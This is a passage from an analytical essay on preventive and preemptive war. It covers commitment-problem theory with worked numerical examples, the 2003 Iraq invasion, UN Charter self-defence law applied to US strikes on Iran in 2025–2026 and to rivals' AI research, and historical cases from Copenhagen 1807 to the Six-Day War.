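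The second failure depends on how much each side cares about the future. Fearon had found that bargaining over sources of power could stay peaceful, but Chadefaux shows that this result assumes both sides are equally patient. If the rising state cares mostly about the present, it won't give up enough now to protect a more patient rival later. He suggests that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy might be the most dangerous pairing, but warns that nobody can observe a government's patience well enough to test the idea.

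A commitment-problem theorist can accept all of this and still ask what stops the rising state from rebuilding. In a two-period model, a concession made in the first period only has to last until the end of the second. Real states deal with each other indefinitely, and a promise not to rebuild is no easier to enforce than a promise not to make new demands. Chadefaux's remedy therefore works best for things like battleships, which take years to replace and are easy for everyone to count.

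### Buildups that everyone can see

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, political scientists at Yale, give even more weight to how easily others can see a buildup. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), they reject the idea that power rises or falls by itself. Their colleague Kocher explains in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a plain-language account, that shifts large and fast enough to create a serious danger of war almost always come from a decision to build new military capabilities. Japan and West Germany grew quickly in the 1980s, but they chose not to build powerful armed forces or nuclear weapons, and Washington never treated their growth as a security threat. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, yet a decision to build a bomb would have transformed the relationship.

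A buildup of this kind costs money now and brings benefits only years later. If a stronger rival can see it, the rival can attack before the weapons are ready. The weaker state knows this, so it doesn't start the buildup. On this argument, the classic commitment problem never causes a war over a fully visible military programme, because the threat of attack has already prevented the programme.

Secrecy changes the result, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a state loses 1 by running a nuclear programme, gains 3 from a finished weapon and loses 4 if attacked. If its rival is sure to see the programme and attack, the state would lose 5 by building, so it won't build. If the rival would detect only one programme in five, the state would gain 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 − 1 = 0.6 on average, so it has a reason to build. Suppose also that the rival would lose 3 if the state got the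 weapon and 1 by carrying out a strike that prevented this. The rival should then attack on suspicion alone whenever it thinks a hidden programme is more than one-third likely. A government that attacked just above that threshold would be acting rationally, but almost two-thirds of its attacks would hit a state that had no programme.

Uncertainty can therefore lead to preventive war against a state that is building in secret, or against one that isn't building but can't prove it. So it matters how well outsiders can observe a buildup, which may be much harder for AI than for warships. Kocher is reassured about China, which crossed the nuclear threshold in 1964 and can't cross it again. A navy able to operate worldwide would take China decades to build in plain view, so Kocher concludes that the United States should be able to deter it from trying.

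That conclusion is too optimistic, because visibility only deters a buildup if the threat to attack is believable. The United States let the Soviet Union and then China acquire the bomb. A rival that can already retaliate with nuclear weapons may not believe a threat of preventive war, even when its whole buildup is visible. Defenders of the older theory can also point out that deterrence here still depends on the commitment problem, since the threat deters only because a stronger rival's later promises could not be trusted. And a government can't easily stop its country's economic growth, even when that growth is as visible as Russia's was before 1914.

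### The Iraq War of 2003

Debs and Monteiro use the American-led invasion of Iraq as their main case of a preventive war caused by uncertainty. Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors found afterwards that the programme was much larger than outsiders had realised. The United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British bombing, and none returned for almost four years.

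In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, in which most of them judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They also believed that Iraq already held chemical and biological weapons. The nuclear evidence was thin. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but specialists at the Department of Energy thought rockets were more likely. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that the programme had restarted.

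Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons after the war, concluded in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only some munitions from before 1991. It also concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild his capabilities once international sanctions ended, and that he had not wanted to look defenceless to Iran.

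The case fits the theory well in one respect, because the United States attacked to prevent a power shift that was not under way. Iraq had trouble proving that it had no weapons programme to a government that remembered the hidden one of 1991. Saddam also had a reason to leave some doubt, since openness might have reassured the United States but could have left him vulnerable to Iran.

A reader commenting on Kocher's article quotes an objection from the political scientist David Lake, who doubts that there was much uncertainty, because practically everyone in the Bush administration was absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons. Another reader cites reports that officials had received contrary intelligence in the autumn of 2002. A defender of Debs and Monteiro can answer that their theory requires only that the truth be hard to observe, and that people often feel certain about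 things they can't see. But a rational government would have been much less certain on evidence this mixed. If Lake is right about what the administration believed, Iraq is a better example of overconfidence than of rational war under uncertainty, which weakens the case for preventive war in practice.

### When half the suspects are innocent

Even a careful government with fairly good intelligence will make this mistake often. Suppose that one suspected state in five really has a secret weapons project. Intelligence agencies correctly flag 80 per cent of the real projects, but they also flag 20 per cent of the innocent states. Among 100 suspects, the results look like this:

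| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real project | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No project | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Half of the 32 flagged states are innocent, although the agencies are right about 80 per cent of all suspects. Innocent suspects are four times as common as guilty ones, so a small error rate among the innocent produces as many false alarms as a high success rate among the guilty produces correct ones. If only one suspect in twenty had a project, the same agencies would be wrong about more than four-fifths of the states they flagged.

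If a second, independent source of this quality also flags a state, the chance that it has a project rises from 50 to 80 per cent, but it stays at 50 per cent if both sources are repeating the same informant. In the Iraqi case, the claim that Saddam had mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, whose story was false.

A supporter of preventive war can say that errors are one more loss to count. With the earlier numbers, where the attacker loses 3 from a real weapon and 1 from a strike, attacking a flagged state prevents an average loss of 1.5 and is still worthwhile. Waiting also fails at times, since the agencies in the table miss one real project in five. This arithmetic is correct, but it depends heavily on the attacker losing little from a strike. If the attacker loses 2 instead of 1, striking a flagged state does it more harm than good on average,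 and the war in Iraq led to years of occupation and insurgency that its planners had not expected. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the people of the country attacked, which is hard to ignore when half of the targets have done nothing.

### Why a weak state might attack first

The standard theory, in which the declining state attacks, also predicts the wrong attacker in some important wars. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Japan and Germany were both rising relative to the United States before they went to war with it in 1941. Japan's economy grew from 15 per cent of the size of America's in 1929 to 23 per cent in 1940, and Germany's from 31 per cent in 1929 to 43 per cent in 1938. Both countries were still much weaker than the United States. The paper also cites an earlier observation by the political scientist A. F. K. Organski that the weaker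 side had started almost all the major wars of recent history, which is hard to reconcile with Copeland's claim that the strongest state usually does.

Their explanation is that peace can be wasteful too. In Fearon's model the size of the prize is fixed, so only war destroys anything. In theirs, the weaker state has to invest before there is anything to divide, and a dominant state can take much of the result through tariffs, sanctions or control of raw materials. Because the dominant state can't credibly promise not to do this, the weaker one expects to keep only a share that reflects its military strength, so it invests too little.

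Suppose that an investment of I produces 20√I. A state that kept everything it produced would invest 100 and produce 200, for a net gain of 100. A state with only a 20 per cent chance of winning a war next year expects to keep about a fifth of what it produces, so it invests just 4 and produces 40. The two states together then gain 36, which means that peace wastes 64 of the possible 100. Suppose also that war costs them a combined 20 this year and 20 next year, and that both value a gain or loss next year at 0.9 of the same amount this year. War then costs 38 in today's terms and avoids waste worth 57.6, so the states fight. If the weaker state had a 50 per cent chance of winning next year, it would invest 25 and peace would waste only 25, worth 22.5 today, so there would be no war.

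Military weakness makes war more likely in this model because it makes peace even worse for the weaker state. That state's chance of winning this year doesn't affect whether war happens, so it may fight now even if it expects to be stronger next year. The dominant state's fear of war can also cause one. It holds back its rival's growth because that growth might become military power, and the rival attacks because it can't grow.

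Japan fits this account best. It depended on imported oil, much of it American, and was trying to build a self-sufficient empire in Asia by conquest. When it moved further into Southeast Asia in July 1941, the United States cut off its oil, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Germany is a harder case. Monteiro and Debs argue that Hitler expected Washington to block his expansion. In their view, he also remembered that American loans had sustained the German economy in the 1920s and that their withdrawal had helped wreck it. But by December 1941 he was already fighting Britain and the Soviet Union for aims that went far beyond economic security. Monteiro and Debs claim only that economic motives were part of the explanation.

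Supporters of the older theory can answer that a decade of growth is weak evidence of what Japanese leaders expected after they lost their oil. The embargo gave them good reason to fear decline. Monteiro and Debs respond that fear of decline isn't enough by itself to explain the war, since the same weakness that made the future look bad also made victory unlikely. Their model explains why war might still look better. The explanation still involves a commitment problem, but the promise that can't be trusted now comes from the stronger state. The model also suggests that restricting a rival's growth instead of attacking it is riskier than it might appear.

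### A statistical test

Individual wars can't show whether expected power shifts generally make attacks more likely. Testing this across many cases is difficult because the theory concerns leaders' expectations, while most data record the power states already have. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to predict future power and used its predictions as a proxy for leaders' expectations. They then tested, for pairs of states, whether one was more likely to start a war when the other's expected chance of winning a future war rose.

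This finding supports the commitment-problem theorists' view that preventive motives are more than a story told about a few famous wars. But a model's forecast is an imperfect guide to what a cabinet feared, and a leader may misjudge a rival even when the model's forecast is accurate. The finding is also about who starts wars, and doesn't show whether those states ended up better off than if they had waited. Bismarck would hardly have been surprised, since he says he spent twenty years after the Luxembourg crisis opposing the theory that Germany should attack before its enemies were ready.

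## The case for a legal and moral ban, and how narrow the exceptions are

Bismarck opposed preventive war because he distrusted forecasts. The law of his time left governments largely free to go to war when they chose. The United Nations Charter ended that freedom in 1945, so a government that attacks first now needs a legal ground even if its forecast is right.

### What the Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Security Council can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto this. A government that attacks without the Council's approval has to justify the attack as self-defence. *Article 51* preserves an "inherent right" of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Collective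 self-defence means helping another state defend itself. A state acting in self-defence must report to the Council immediately, and may continue until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

Customary law, which grows out of practices that governments regard as binding, also requires defensive force to be necessary and proportionate. Lawyers usually trace these conditions to the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that rebels against British rule in Canada were using in December 1837 to carry supplies across the Niagara River. British forces crossed to the American side at night, set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain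 also had to show that its forces had done nothing excessive. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the test in 1842 and claimed that the raid had met it.

This is an odd foundation for the law on attacking first, because the rebels were already fighting, the target was a private ship, and war itself was still lawful. But governments still cite Webster's formula, and the Nuremberg tribunal applied it in 1946 when it rejected the claim that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. Nobody can apply the formula literally, because it requires that there be no moment for deliberation, and planning an air raid takes deliberation. Most lawyers take it to require that the expected attack be close and that only force could stop it.

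### Three readings of self-defence

On the strictest reading, a state has the right of self-defence only once an armed attack has begun. The legal scholar Ian Brownlie defended this view in 1963, and the Iranian government holds it now. A practical advantage of this view is that outsiders can usually check whether an attack has happened, but not whether a government really expected one.

In a letter to the Security Council published by the United Nations (2025), Iran argued that the International Court of Justice has consistently ruled out force against potential future threats. This is roughly right about preventive attacks but wrong if it is meant to cover preemptive ones. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the Court declined to decide whether a state may respond to an imminent attack, because neither side had raised the question. It declined again in Congo v. Uganda (2005), though it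 added that Article 51 doesn't allow force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the limits in its text.

The strict reading also leaves room for argument about when an attack begins. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein held that a state may intercept an attack its enemy has already committed to. On his account, the US Navy could lawfully have sunk the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor.

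The American and British governments have long gone further and claimed a right to use force against an imminent attack. Brian Finucane, a lawyer who once helped draft the reports that Washington sends under Article 51, describes this position in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* and adds that the United States has never adopted a legal theory of preventive self-defence. Even in 2003, when officials spoke publicly about preemption, its formal case for invading Iraq was that Iraq had broken a Security Council ceasefire resolution. In 2004 a panel appointed by Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general, accepted force against imminent attacks if no other means would work. It told governments with evidence of a more distant danger to take that evidence to the Council.

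A third group keeps the word "imminent" but loosens its meaning. In the National Security Strategy of 2002, the Bush administration argued that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction would not visibly mobilise armies. It therefore proposed to adapt the concept of imminent threat and to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". This drops most of what Webster's test required, because an attack at an unknown time may be one that nobody has yet thought of.

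Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, offered a more careful version in 2012. His principles concern attacks by armed groups such as al-Qaeda. To decide whether an attack is imminent, he would have a government weigh:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity;
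- how much harm it would probably do if nobody acted;
- whether there will be later chances to stop it with less harm to others.

A government does not need to know where the attack will come or exactly what form it will take, but it must have a reasonable and objective basis for thinking that one is imminent. The State Department's legal adviser adopted these factors in 2016, and the British and Australian governments followed in 2017. The factors make good sense for a group that has already carried out several bombings and is hiding while it prepares another. Applying them to a state that has not attacked is much more doubtful, because there is no pattern of armed activity and the government has only estimates of probability and harm.

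### The Security Council and Iraq's reactor

The Council considered a preventive strike in June 1981, after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that the reactor would soon be running and that bombing it after that would spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so it had to act before then.

The Council rejected this unanimously. In Resolution 487 it strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter and called on Israel not to repeat it. It also recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, considered Iraq entitled to redress, and asked Israel to open its nuclear facilities to international inspection, but it imposed no sanctions.

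Finucane quotes an American statement that nobody had shown Iraq was planning an attack, and that a country's military strength, however dangerous to others, does not by itself justify using force against it in self-defence. If that was the reason for the vote, it rules out all preventive strikes. But Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, told the Council that her government's judgement rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. This narrower reason leaves open how Washington would have judged the same raid after a serious attempt at diplomacy. Resolution 487 is therefore strong evidence that governments didn't accept Israel's argument in 1981, but weaker evidence that they all rejected it for the same reason.

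### The moral line

A legal ban could still be a bad rule, so it also needs a moral defence. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer found Webster's test too narrow because it permits little more than a reflexive response to an attack already under way. He proposed that a state may attack first when it faces a sufficient threat, meaning that its rival clearly intends to injure it, the rival's active preparations make that intent dangerous, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thought Israel's attack in 1967 met this standard.

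A change in the balance of power doesn't justify striking first, because a country can grow stronger without threatening anyone. A government that is preparing an invasion is morally different because it has already acted against its neighbour. If a country has only become richer or better armed, an attacker would be killing its soldiers and civilians for a decision to invade that nobody has made yet.

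Consequentialists reply that people who would die in a later, larger war matter just as much. Suppose a rival has a one-in-ten chance of starting a war that would kill 100,000 people, and a strike killing 1,000 would remove the danger. Waiting would lead to 10,000 deaths on average, so the strike would save a net 9,000 lives. Walzer sets out an old form of this argument, which eighteenth-century writers used to defend wars for the balance of power, and answers it with Edmund Burke's worry that such reasoning leads to endless wars.

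The numbers support Burke's point. If the strike itself has a one-in-ten chance of setting off the big war, it kills 11,000 people on average and is worse than waiting. A permission to strike would make that chance larger, because the rival would have the same permission. As Annan's panel put it, "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." The rival can read the same forecasts, work out that it is a likely target, and attack first. Once preparations for a preventive strike are visible, the target also has a case for *preemption*, which most governments regard as lawful.

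The argument against a general permission for preventive force is convincing, but less so against a narrow exception. The philosopher David Luban, who argued against a general permission in 2004, would still allow preventive force against a state with a militaristic record and a violent ideology that is building up the capacity to do serious harm. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed in the same year that governments submit their evidence to an international body before attacking, and accept an impartial inquiry afterwards and penalties if the evidence proves false. The weakness of Luban's exception is that each government would apply it to its own enemies. Buchanan and Keohane's proposal addresses that problem, but no state has agreed to be judged this way, and it is hard to imagine a great power doing so over an attack it thought vital.

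### The American case against Iran

American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In the *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (United Nations, 2025), Washington described the raid as collective self-defence and also cited its "vital" interests in eliminating Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, while talks about the programme were still under way.

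Ambassador Michael Waltz reported the new war to the Council in the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). He claimed that the United States was defending its forces, shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and its allies, particularly Israel. He called the operation the latest stage of an "ongoing" armed conflict and said that Washington had exhausted peaceful means. He argued that any judgement of imminence had to consider Iran's conduct since the 1979 hostage crisis and how dangerous it would be with nuclear weapons. He wrote that Iran had been building missiles since June 2025 to shield its efforts to restore the nuclear programme, but he didn't identify a specific attack that Iran was about to make.

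Finucane's main criticism is that the war was unnecessary and therefore unlawful. Omani mediators had said shortly before the attack that technical talks would continue the following week. He also points out that old wrongs don't create a permanent right to use force. Any right the hostage crisis gave the United States ended long ago, not least because the two governments settled the crisis in the Algiers Accords.

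Other officials gave reasons that are hard to reconcile. Israel's defence minister called the attack preemptive, and President Trump spoke of an imminent threat without giving specifics, according to The Straits Times' *Rubio says planned Israeli action against Iran prompted US strikes*. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, suggested that Iran was planning preemptive strikes of its own, the Arms Control Association reports, but an unnamed official had indicated on the day of the attack that there was no imminent nuclear threat.

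The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told reporters on 2 March that Washington knew Israel was going to attack and expected Iran to respond by hitting American forces. "There absolutely was an imminent threat," he said, as quoted in NDTV's *Won't Sit And Absorb Blow*. If he was right about Iran's plans, the United States had a preemptive motive for attacking, in the ordinary sense. But that motive is a very weak legal ground, because Iran's expected attack depended on an Israeli attack that the United States could have tried to stop, and Webster's test requires that there be no other means. Otherwise any alliance could manufacture an imminent threat by having one ally plan an attack and the other cite the expected retaliation.

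Rubio also gave a preventive reason. *Marco Rubio*, a Romanian news report (Moise, 2026), says he argued that within about a year or a year and a half Iran would have been strong enough to deter any outside intervention. He was still making this argument in September, when he credited Trump with stopping Iran before it reached a "line of immunity" (Curtis, 2026, *Marco Rubio Says President Trump Prevented Iran From Reaching a 'Line of Immunity'*, in the conservative outlet Townhall). This is almost exactly the declining state's reasoning in Fearon's model. It may well explain the timing better than the talk of imminence does, but it is the justification that has had the least acceptance in law.

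### A conflict that never ended

In April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, stopped relying on the claim that an attack was imminent. In a memorandum, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduced as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), he argued that Iran, Israel and the United States had been in an armed conflict since at least June 2025, and that the ceasefire after the June strikes had only paused it. If so, Washington didn't have to show that a new attack was imminent before it resumed fighting. JINSA's *You Bet This Is A War of Choice. Just Not America's*, a defence of the war from a pro-Israel policy institute, makes the same argument and cites an American intelligence report that Iran's military had helped with at least 190 attacks by allied militias between October 2023 and November 2024.

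Those attacks are the strongest part of the American case because they happened and killed people. Whether they count as *Iran's* attacks depends on its role in them. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court held that a state is responsible for an armed attack if it sends armed bands to carry it out or is substantially involved in sending them, but not if it only supplies weapons. Rubinstein claimed that Iran had directed some of the operations and taken part in them. Iran also fired missiles and drones directly at Israel in April and October 2024, though Finucane notes that Israel had first struck an Iranian government building in Damascus and killed a Hamas official in Tehran.

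In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*, Finucane replies that Rubinstein confuses the law on how states fight, which applies in any conflict no matter who began it, with the law on whether a state may resort to force at all. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but nobody thinks this made the 2022 invasion lawful. Trump had also announced the "Official END" of the June war, and Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on the United States or Israel after it.

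Rubinstein relied on a 2016 speech in which one of his predecessors, Brian Egan, said that a state already acting lawfully against an armed group needn't reassess imminence before every further action. Egan was talking about the Islamic State, which the United States was fighting continuously. Rubinstein applied the principle to Iran, even though the United States and Iran had spent eight months under a ceasefire and in on-and-off negotiations. Dinstein had once defended the Osirak raid similarly, arguing that Iraq and Israel had been at war since 1948, but the UN Security Council still condemned the raid. By the same reasoning, Iran could cite the bombing of June 2025, declare the conflict unfinished, and attack American forces whenever it chose, without showing that an attack against it was imminent.

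If self-defence requires an armed attack, the American case depends on treating the militia attacks and the exchanges of 2024 as Iranian attacks that still called for a response in 2026, which is a strained argument. If an imminent attack is enough, the evidence the administration made public doesn't show one, apart from the retaliation Rubio expected. More than 100 international law experts reached that conclusion in a letter described in The Straits Times' *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's 'aggression' over decades*. The Bethlehem factors support Washington's case more, since Iran had a long record of violence and a nuclear attack would be catastrophic. But they also include the probability of an attack and whether there will be later chances to prevent it, and both count against Washington because Iran had no nuclear weapon and was still negotiating. The war fits comfortably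 only within the language of the 2002 Strategy.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, made the opposite case in an article for Japan's Kyodo news agency on 13 November 2026. He argued that possible future threats can't justify self-defence under Article 51, and that if they could, any government could start a preventive war on its own judgement. He called the attack an act of aggression under a UN General Assembly definition that also covers the blockade of ports. He said the United States owed Iran full reparation and guarantees that it would not attack again, and that Iran retains its right of self-defence.

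Most governments have accepted roughly the general rule he states, though many would also allow force against an imminent attack. His account of the facts is more selective. The definition of aggression he cites also covers sending armed bands to attack another state, which Israel and the United States accuse Iran of doing, and he doesn't answer that charge. EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on the operation.

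### When the threat is research

Iran at least had missiles and a programme that could have led to a bomb. A rival's progress in AI research is harder to fit into any of these readings of imminence, because the term has always referred to an attack, and research is not an attack.

The law is easiest to apply when a government is about to attack with an AI system. If it were preparing a cyberattack that would kill people on the scale of a bombing campaign, many governments would treat that as an armed attack, and a state with good evidence could argue that the threat was imminent, as it would before a conventional attack. The research that produced the system would be no more relevant to that argument than the research behind a missile.

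A government might instead claim that its rival is about to acquire a decisive capability, as Israel did about Osirak. This is not a lawful ground for attack even when the rival already has the weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to hold that possessing nuclear weapons is in itself an unlawful threat of force. If possessing nuclear weapons doesn't justify an attack, training an AI model hardly could. There is also no clear threshold for AI. Engineers can say when a reactor will start up, but researchers don't agree on what would count as AGI or how to tell when a laboratory has built it.

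Rubinstein's memorandum contains a stronger argument. In a footnote he wrote that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack by a regime like Iran's would come before it obtained the weapon, so a rule that made its victims wait would make self-defence futile. An advocate of striking AI projects could easily adapt this argument. Armies take weeks to mobilise, but a government might be able to turn a finished AI system against its rivals within hours, with no troop movements to give warning. Walzer's requirement of active preparation might then be met only when it was too late to act.

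This is a real problem for the narrow readings, but the idea of a last opportunity is a poor substitute for imminence. It depends on what the attacker will still be able to destroy, not on what the target intends. A country that moved its computers underground to protect them from bombing would bring the last opportunity closer, and so make itself a lawful target. Rubio's "line of immunity" has the same flaw. A government that feared falling behind could also treat every new generation of chips as its last opportunity to attack.

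In 1997 the International Court of Justice said that a distant peril could count as "imminent" if it was certain and inevitable. Hungary had withdrawn from a joint dam project on the Danube and pleaded necessity, a defence for states that break an obligation to escape a grave and imminent peril. The Court found Hungary's fears too uncertain, and it would be very hard to show that a danger forecast from AI met the test. Necessity also can't excuse aggression, so it would not make a bombing raid lawful, even if a government feared that a rival would lose control of its AI by accident. The plea might otherwise suit that case, because without hostile intent there is no attack to defend against.

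Under the Charter, a state that fears a rival's buildup can go to the Security Council, which can act against a threat to the peace before anyone has attacked. But the United States and China can each veto the authorisation of force against themselves, and their AI projects are the ones a rival would most want to stop.

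## Was an attack coming? Strikes on forces thought ready to move

The narrow legal exception for imminent attacks is useful only if governments can tell when an attack is coming. Dan Reiter lists only three preemptive wars since 1815: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Britain's seizure of the Danish fleet in 1807 and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 also targeted forces that the attacker expected to face later. There is no good evidence in any of these five cases that the enemy had decided to attack by the time of the strike, although Egypt had come close in 1967.

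### Copenhagen, 1807

In July 1807 Napoleon and the Russian tsar made peace at Tilsit, leaving Britain almost alone against France. The British had defeated the main French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar two years earlier, and George Canning, the foreign secretary, feared that Napoleon would replace his lost ships with neutral Denmark's. Canning had reports that Napoleon was forming a naval league against Britain and that the Danes were getting their fleet ready for sea.

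He was largely right about Napoleon. The secret terms of Tilsit committed France and Russia to forcing Denmark into the war if Britain refused to make peace, and at the end of July Napoleon told his foreign minister to threaten the Danes with invasion. But the reports about the Danes were wrong. Most of their warships were in harbour and not ready to sail, and most of their army was in the south, guarding against the French.

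Britain demanded that Denmark hand over its fleet until the end of the war. When the Danes refused, the British landed an army, bombarded Copenhagen for three nights and killed perhaps 2,000 civilians. They sailed home with about fifteen ships of the line, the largest warships of the time. The raid did what Canning wanted, since Napoleon never got the ships and Denmark did not replace them. But it also drove Denmark into an alliance with Napoleon that autumn, and Danish gunboats attacked British shipping until 1814.

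Canning's motive was preventive, though he had very little time to act. The commitment problem was unusual because the Danes may have meant to stay neutral but couldn't guarantee that Napoleon would not take their fleet.

The memory of the successful raid also made a later rival more suspicious. A century later, German naval officers worried that Britain would "Copenhagen" their own growing fleet, and the British admiral John Fisher did suggest it to the king. Levy complains that most case studies look only at the attacker and neglect such fears in the rising state.

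### Germany and Russia's plans for 1917

In 1914, German commanders were confident of beating Russia alone for years to come, as Levy points out, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together. Russia was adopting a "Great Programme" that would add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways to carry Russian troops west much faster. Germany's plan to send most of its army against France first depended on Russia mobilising slowly. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged him in spring 1914 to bring about a preventive war while Germany could still win.

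The Russian programme was real, but historians disagree about how much it explains Germany's decisions in the July crisis. Fritz Fischer, who reopened the debate in the 1960s, thought German leaders used the crisis to start a war they already wanted. Others think the German government acted out of fear, and they also blame other governments for the war. The Russian programme was partly a response to Germany's own large army expansion of 1913, and there is little sign that Russian ministers meant to attack once it was complete.

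Russia was not about to attack at the end of July either. It ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, after Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia. But the Russian army could stay mobilised for weeks without fighting, and the tsar promised the Kaiser that it would do nothing provocative while talks continued. Germany's plan did not allow it to wait, because its troops had to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilising. Germany also lost some of its head start each day it held off while Russia mobilised. This put Germany under pressure to strike first, but the pressure came mostly from its own war plan. Some officers welcomed the Russian order. When news of it reached Berlin, a Bavarian officer found beaming faces at the War Ministry.

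Moltke had feared a two-front war in 1917, but by attacking, Germany entered one immediately. Its army got close to Paris in about five weeks before the French and British stopped it at the Marne. The war lasted four more years, killed about two million German soldiers and ended the monarchy.

### Pearl Harbor, 1941

Japanese naval planners calculated that their fleet was a little over 70 per cent as strong as the American one in late 1941. They expected the figure to fall to about 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944, because Congress had voted for a huge naval expansion in 1940. The American oil embargo gave Japan another reason not to wait, because its navy had fuel for two years at most. Copeland, writing in the same collection as Levy, traces Japan's fears back to the trade barriers of the Depression, which threatened to cut it off from the resources it needed.

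The United States was not about to attack. It had moved its fleet to Hawaii in 1940 and was sending heavy bombers to the Philippines, mainly to deter Japan. In early December, President Roosevelt privately told the British that they could count on American support if Japan attacked their territory. Japanese leaders may therefore have been right to think they couldn't seize Southeast Asia's oil without fighting the United States. But the American attack they feared would have been a response to their own invasion. Rubio's argument about Iranian retaliation in 2026 has the same weakness.

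On 7 December about 350 Japanese aircraft hit all eight battleships at Pearl Harbor, sank four of them and killed most of the 2,403 Americans who died that day. Japan lost 29 aircraft. But the American aircraft carriers were at sea, the fuel tanks and repair yards survived, and six of the eight battleships returned to service. Japan conquered the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies within six months, then lost four carriers at Midway in June 1942. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack, had warned the prime minister in 1940 that he could promise successes for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow.

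As Monteiro and Debs argued, fear of decline doesn't fully explain Pearl Harbor, because Japan's chance of winning was so poor. Levy calls the attack an important exception to the rule that weaker states rarely attack stronger ones whose lead is growing. One explanation he offers is that people facing losses tend to take bigger risks. If so, Japan's leaders didn't fit one of Fearon's assumptions, that neither side likes to gamble.

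### China crosses the Yalu, 1950

By early October 1950, United Nations forces under American command had driven the North Korean army out of the South and were crossing the 38th parallel, the old border between North and South. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed. Mao Zedong argued that an American army on the Yalu River, Korea's border with China, would threaten industry in north-east China and tie down Chinese troops indefinitely. President Truman had sent the navy to protect Taiwan in June, so Mao saw American pressure on more than one side. He expected to have to fight the United States eventually and preferred to do it in Korea.

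Truman did not plan to invade China, and he said in November that he had never intended to carry the war there. Mao had some reason to doubt this. In June the United States had said it was fighting only to restore South Korea, but once it was winning it set out to unify all of Korea. The UN commander, Douglas MacArthur, had instructions to use only Korean troops near the border, yet he ordered American troops towards it. He later wanted to bomb targets inside China, and Truman dismissed him for disagreeing publicly over widening the war. The stronger side's promise of restraint was therefore hard to believe, as the theory predicts.

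Mao had motives besides security. The historian Chen Jian argues that Mao also wanted to keep the revolution moving at home and raise China's standing in Asia, and that he was leaning towards intervention before the Americans crossed the parallel. Allen Whiting, in an older account, puts more weight on fear for the border. The two explanations could both be true, but if Chen is right, China might have intervened even if the Americans had stopped at the parallel.

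Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu secretly on 19 October. They pulled back after a first round of fighting. On 24 November MacArthur launched what he hoped would be a final offensive. The main Chinese attack began the next day and drove UN forces out of almost all of North Korea by the end of December. Chinese troops took Seoul in January, and UN forces recaptured it in March 1951. The war then stalled near the old border until the armistice of July 1953.

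China lost at least 180,000 dead. Its attack achieved more than Germany's or Japan's because it kept American troops away from the Yalu, but it failed to push them out of Korea. The war also led the United States to commit to defending Taiwan.

### The Six-Day War, 1967

Egypt moved troops into the Sinai desert in mid-May 1967, after the Soviet Union falsely reported that Israel was massing forces against Syria. President Nasser then told UN peacekeepers to leave and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's route to the Red Sea. At the end of the month Jordan signed a defence pact that put its army under Egyptian command. By early June Egypt had about 100,000 men in Sinai. Israel had called up its reserves, and its economy couldn't spare so many workers for long.

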